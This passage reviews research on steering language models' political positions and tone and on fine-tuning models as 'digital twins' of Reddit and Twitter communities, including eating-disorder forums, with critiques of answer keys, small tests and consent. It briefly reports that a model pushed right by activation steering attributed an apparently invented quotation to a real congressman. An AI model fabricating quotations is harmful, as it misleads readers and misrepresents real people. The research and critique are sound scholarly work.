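Chen and colleagues found these large shifts in models' positions. He and colleagues measured tone, and found that the instruction-tuned models stayed closer to liberals on COVID-19 even when asked for a conservative tweet. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model's tone and positions can change separately.

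Prompts alone can move a model's political positions a long way. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the political compass test as 200,000 invented people. When they added the label "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions, every model moved in that direction on both axes. Llama-3.1-70B moved by 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social one, on scales that run from −10 to 10. The label "left-libertarian" worked less consistently, and three of the four smaller models moved to the right on the economic axis.

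Suitable training can also change a model's tone. In the 2023 study, fine-tuning on real tweets brought the emotions expressed by Llama-2-7b-chat much closer to people's. It was one of the models whose tone had stayed too cheerful under steering. Real tweets give a model examples of how conservatives write, which the label alone does not provide.

Graham and colleagues compared prompting and training more directly by putting five of the training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. On economics, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On unrelated topics, the examples often shifted the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but usually much less. Describing a political character in the prompt changed the tone strongly but the positions less coherently. This is almost the reverse of the contrast between the two Lerman studies, so their results are compatible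 because of what each study measured and how much information the model received about the group, not because tone is harder to change than opinion.

### Where is the leaning stored?

Two later studies looked inside models to try to explain why training on one political topic also shifts answers on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the dataset from Chen and colleagues to train left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small Llama and Qwen models. They then looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity differed most between the two versions. They called those that differed on all six topics general political neurons. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers right on every topic.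 Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

This suggests that training on race changes answers about science partly because both depend on the same neurons. When the researchers froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, their average measure of spill-over in Llama-3.1-8B fell by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. They report a fall of 20.6%, apparently because they treat the absolute drop of 0.206 as a percentage. Most of the spill-over remained, so these neurons can't be its only cause.

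In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) shifted the same model's output without fine-tuning. Tam recorded Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, then trained a simple classifier to find the direction in that activity that best separates Republican from Democratic tweets. At layer 18 of 32, a randomly chosen Republican tweet lay further along this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right only 64% of the time, so its internal activity contains more information about partisanship than its answers show.

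Tam then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it completed sentences. The model described Medicare for All as fairer and more effective when pushed left. When pushed right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a real Republican congressman. It wrote against repealing Obamacare in both cases. Removing the direction produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders but a conservative view of Medicare for All. Tam suggests that the model may encode partisanship along several directions, or rebuild it in later layers, which would also help explain why freezing one set of neurons stopped only part of the spill-over.

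## Can a model be trained to speak for an online community?

Surveys are slow and expensive, and people often distort their answers on sensitive subjects. Surveys work worst for stigmatised or scattered groups, whose members may be hard to find or unwilling to talk to a researcher. Many of these people talk to each other online, so Lerman's group has tried training models on a community's posts and then surveying the models, which the researchers call digital twins. Lerman told Cohen that the team's technology can "recreate more authentic human communication patterns" and help researchers understand how people talk to each other.

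An early attempt used tweets about the 2020 American presidential election. In *Reading Between the Tweets* (2024), He, Rao and colleagues sorted about 135,000 users into communities by the news outlets they shared. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for each of the 20 largest communities. During training, they repeatedly updated each community's data with tweets from the communities it retweeted, assuming that people mostly retweet those they agree with. Each model then completed phrases such as "X is the" for 30 politicians and social groups, and a classifier scored how positive the completions were. These scores matched the ratings in a 2020 survey of 3,080 American adults better than earlier methods had.

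However, GPT-2 is a base model. It can finish a sentence about a politician, but it can't reliably pick an answer from a list, so it can't take an ordinary survey. Raw posts also contain a lot of off-topic material, and a model trained on them learns that too.

### Writing a survey from forum posts

In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by having GPT-4o turn posts into questions and answers. The posts, from 2019 to 2022, came from five political forums on Reddit (r/Liberal, r/NeutralPolitics, r/Anarcho_Capitalism, r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald) and three diet forums (r/keto, r/WeightLossAdvice and r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders).

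The researchers used a clustering program to group posts by topic and kept the topics that appeared in every forum or all but one, which left 41 in politics and 148 in diet. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o batches of 50 random comments per forum and asked for three open questions and two multiple-choice ones, each with an answer for every forum. They instructed it to write questions that would separate the forums, and to rely on the comments rather than its prior knowledge of the forums. Generating the data cost about $2 for politics and $5 for diet.

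One open-ended question was how the government should tax legal marijuana. GPT-4o's answer for r/Liberal was that the taxes should fund public services and health programmes. Its answer for r/Anarcho_Capitalism was that there should be little or no tax, to prevent black markets. On a multiple-choice question about the main concern with young people using marijuana, GPT-4o chose mental health for r/Liberal, harder drugs for r/Conservative and addiction for r/AskThe_Donald.

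The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 separately for each forum, using the open questions from 85% of the batches, and tested them on the multiple-choice questions from the other 15%. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as correct if it matched GPT-4o's answer for that forum. The researchers call GPT-4o's answers "semi-ground truths".

### Fine-tuning against the forum's name

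They compared fine-tuning with two simpler methods that leave the model unchanged. One put the 300 most relevant comments from the forum into the prompt. The other, called steering, gave the model only the forum's name and asked for the answer its members would choose. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the five political forums. "New topics" refers to a second test, in which the training and test questions shared no topics.

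| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, new topics | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the prompt | 21.7 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
| Forum's name in the prompt | 61.6 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuning and forum's name | 63.0 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 66.5 |

Fine-tuning worked much better than putting comments in the prompt, but this comparison means little for Llama. With comments in the prompt, Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it often responded to the long prompt with irrelevant text.

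Giving the model the forum's name was a stronger alternative, and it did about as well as fine-tuning in three of the four columns. Only GPT-3.5 on familiar topics gained much from fine-tuning alone. On the diet forums, fine-tuning beat the name every time, but by only 1 to 3 points. Steering by party had done little to change the political lean of models' tone, but here the models only had to pick an opinion, and they had probably seen plenty of Reddit in training.

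The tests are too small to reliably detect differences of a few points. The r/Liberal test had only about 24 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 4 points, and the margin of error is around 20 points either way. Even the averages in the table are based on about 140 answers and have a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

He and colleagues point out that steering needs a community with a recognisable name. Fine-tuning would still work for the many online groups without one, such as people who retweet each other but don't belong to any forum. This is a good argument for fine-tuning, but the Reddit study did not test it on such a group.

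### How good is the answer key?

All these scores depend on GPT-4o having read the forums correctly. To check this, annotators who knew the subject searched the forums for relevant posts, then answered 20 of the political questions and 10 of the diet questions on the forums' behalf. They agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of the questions for r/Liberal, 65% for r/Anarcho_Capitalism and 55% for each of the two conservative forums. They did not check r/NeutralPolitics. On the diet forums, agreement was 70%, 60% and, for r/EDAnonymous, 50%.

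He and colleagues describe this as strong agreement for most forums. It is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but it's a weak basis for an answer key. Suppose a model matches the key on 60% of questions and people match it on 55%. If their correct answers overlap as little as possible, the model and the people agree with each other on only 15% of questions. If their correct answers overlap as much as possible and they also choose the same wrong answers, they agree on 95%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 39%. The scores in the table are compatible with any of these, so we can't infer from them how often a digital twin would answer as a forum's members would. The annotators may have been wrong too, since they were also answering for other people.

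GPT-4o also wrote both the training answers and the answer key. If it misread a forum the same way both times, a fine-tuned model would score well by reproducing that mistake. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate their results.

The prompt to GPT-4o also named the forums. Although GPT-4o was told to use only the comments, it may have drawn on a forum's reputation, as would a model steered with the forum's name. The two could then agree without either reflecting what members think. This might partly explain why steering with the name did so well, although the study can't show it.

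The team tried to survey members directly by posting the questions on the forums, but moderators removed the posts immediately and some forums banned the team's accounts.

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from Lerman's group, has a better answer key. The team used 30 pairs of contrasting forums, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, and labelled them only "r/A" and "r/B" when asking GPT-4o to write questions and answers. Four annotators familiar with Reddit agreed with GPT-4o's answers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which is high. The best of 13 models reached about 65% accuracy, against a reported 81% for people. That gap is hard to interpret because the annotators chose between two answers, whereas the example question for the models has at least three. GPT-4o still wrote both the examples and the test.

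### Training on a community's own tweets

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*, trained on the posts themselves, without GPT-4o's summaries. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders from late 2022 and early 2023, found clusters of users who often retweeted each other, and sorted the clusters into six communities. One promoted eating disorders, another opposed them, and the other four centred on keto and dieting, weight-loss drugs, body image, and healthy lifestyles.

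The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 for each community on up to 10,000 tweets paired with instructions such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 general-purpose examples so the models would still follow other instructions. For comparison, they gave an untuned Llama 3 a prompt containing 250 of a community's tweets, each cut to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Both versions then generated tweets on 27 topics, and the researchers discarded any fine-tuned output that closely copied a real tweet. They compared emotional tone using the same Jensen-Shannon measure as the affect study. In most communities, the fine-tuned model's tone was closer to that of the real tweets. An annotator who knew these communities also compared 300 pairs of tweets, one from each version, and judged the fine-tuned model's tweet a better match in 248.

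The main exception was the community discussing weight-loss drugs, where the fine-tuned model scored 1.99 on a measure of distance in meaning and the prompted model scored 0.90 (lower is better). The fine-tuned model scored lower in the other five communities.

The 248 wins are impressive, but one person judged them, using criteria that included capitalisation and in-group slang. A model trained on raw tweets would probably pick these up even if it had learned nothing about the members' beliefs. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify a tweet's community, and it did better on the fine-tuned models' tweets (an F1 of 0.53) than on the prompted model's (0.40).

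However, a model's output can be easy to recognise as a particular community's without being realistic. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) grouped the users of 112 Reddit forums in five ways and fine-tuned a small IBM model on each grouping. Grouping users by forum made the output easiest to assign to the right community but least similar to real text, with a score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grouping them by the content of their posts gave the highest similarity score, 0.21, but the least recognisable output. A model may become recognisable partly by exaggerating what is distinctive about a group, as the imitations of X users did.

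### A health questionnaire for a community

Chu and colleagues then gave their fine-tuned models part of a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen individuals for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. The first of four criteria is a score, with higher scores meaning greater risk, and the other three are either met or not.

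| Community | Score | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting eating disorders | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Body image | 15.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Opposing eating disorders | 13.3 | 0 of 3 |

The order of the scores is plausible. The models can distinguish a community that glorifies thinness from one that criticises diet culture, but so could anyone reading the tweets. The keto result would be more useful if it is right, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the keto community may be a gateway to eating disorders. But no members took the questionnaire, so the scores can't be checked against their answers.

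It's also unclear what a community's score means. The questionnaire's designers meant it for one person describing their own behaviour, while the model blends thousands of people's public posts. The majority vote hides variation as well. If 20 of the model's 50 answers indicated a symptom, the result would be the same as if none did.

### Consent and the risk of misjudging people

People who post on a support forum are unlikely to expect researchers to build a model that answers questions in their place. He and colleagues recognise this, and promise to anonymise posts, study groups rather than individuals, and seek explicit consent "where possible". Getting consent will rarely be possible at this scale, since the data from r/EDAnonymous alone include about 347,000 comments. The problem is more serious because the moderators removed the survey. They may not object to research on public posts,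 but a digital twin lets researchers question a community that has just turned them away.

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) describe a method that learns a community's norms from the replies it tends to accept, including in eating disorder forums. They warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent, because it reflects the members most able or willing to take part. Such data contains little from quiet members or those whom moderators have driven out, so a model trained on it would not speak for them.

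Chu and colleagues argue that screening a whole community is less intrusive than diagnosing its members one by one. But they accept that it could mislabel people and lead to unjustified bans or deleted posts, and that members who fear surveillance might censor themselves or leave. For example, some people follow a ketogenic diet to control epilepsy, and a platform that acted on the table above would treat them as part of a high-risk group. The researchers want human moderators to review the model's decisions, which seems like the minimum, given that nobody has tested the scores on people.

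The models could also cause harm directly. A model that faithfully imitates a community promoting eating disorders can produce more of the same material, and advertisers could use its answers to target vulnerable people. Chu and colleagues say they will release their code only to researchers with a legitimate purpose, but their paper gives a public GitHub address for the code and data.

### Do newer models reproduce communities better?

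Three benchmarks from 2026 compare models' output with what people on Reddit wrote or voted for, so they don't rely on GPT-4o for the answers. Models still struggle on all three.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro write comments on news stories about COVID-19 that users had posted to 207 forums in 2020. GPT-5 labelled the tone of these comments and of 9,947 real ones. Adding the forum's name to the prompt helped both models reproduce how forums differ in overall attitude, but it did much less for reactions to particular stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro's comments had the right attitude (positive, negative or neutral) 63% of the time with the name and 59% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell slightly with the name, from 63% to 62%. There was little room to improve, because copying the attitude of the most upvoted real comment was right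 only 68% of the time.

About 22% of the real Reddit comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without information about the forum. Giving it the forum's name and description, and asking it to reason step by step, brought its share down to 22%. But its comments then matched the tone of a real reaction to the same story less often, in 31% of cases instead of 36%. The model was sarcastic roughly as often as Reddit users, but not about the same things. The tone match improved in 71 forums and got worse in 103.

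Both Gemini models were also too negative about stories that people had reacted to neutrally or positively, so models asked to write a Reddit comment about a supplied news story are not always too cheerful. The chat models in the 2024 affect study had been too positive.

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the comments a community values. They took 75,000 comments from 15 forums, half from the top 5% by votes and half from the bottom 70%. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when it also saw the comment being answered and a description of the forum. Small fine-tuned language models scored between 0.64 and 0.71, and a text classifier trained separately for each forum averaged 0.74.

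This is better evidence for training than the 2024 Reddit study, because the answer key comes from the communities' own votes. It does not show that the trained models could answer a survey, since they only sorted existing comments. The newest prompted model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and larger models might narrow the gap.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses a task closer to a survey. The researchers gave 17 models a description of a Reddit community, a post and about four real comments, and asked which comment the community preferred, again judging by votes. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right 30% of the time, not far above guessing, although it had scored about 60% on GPT-4o's political questions. The new task is harder because all the options come from the same discussion and people upvote jokes as well as opinions. Still,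 the drop suggests that a good score on GPT-4o's answer key is weak evidence that a model can predict a community's preferences.

Lin and Wei also found that accuracy was lower for forums with fewer subscribers. That is a particular problem for digital twins, since ordinary surveys often fail to reach small communities.
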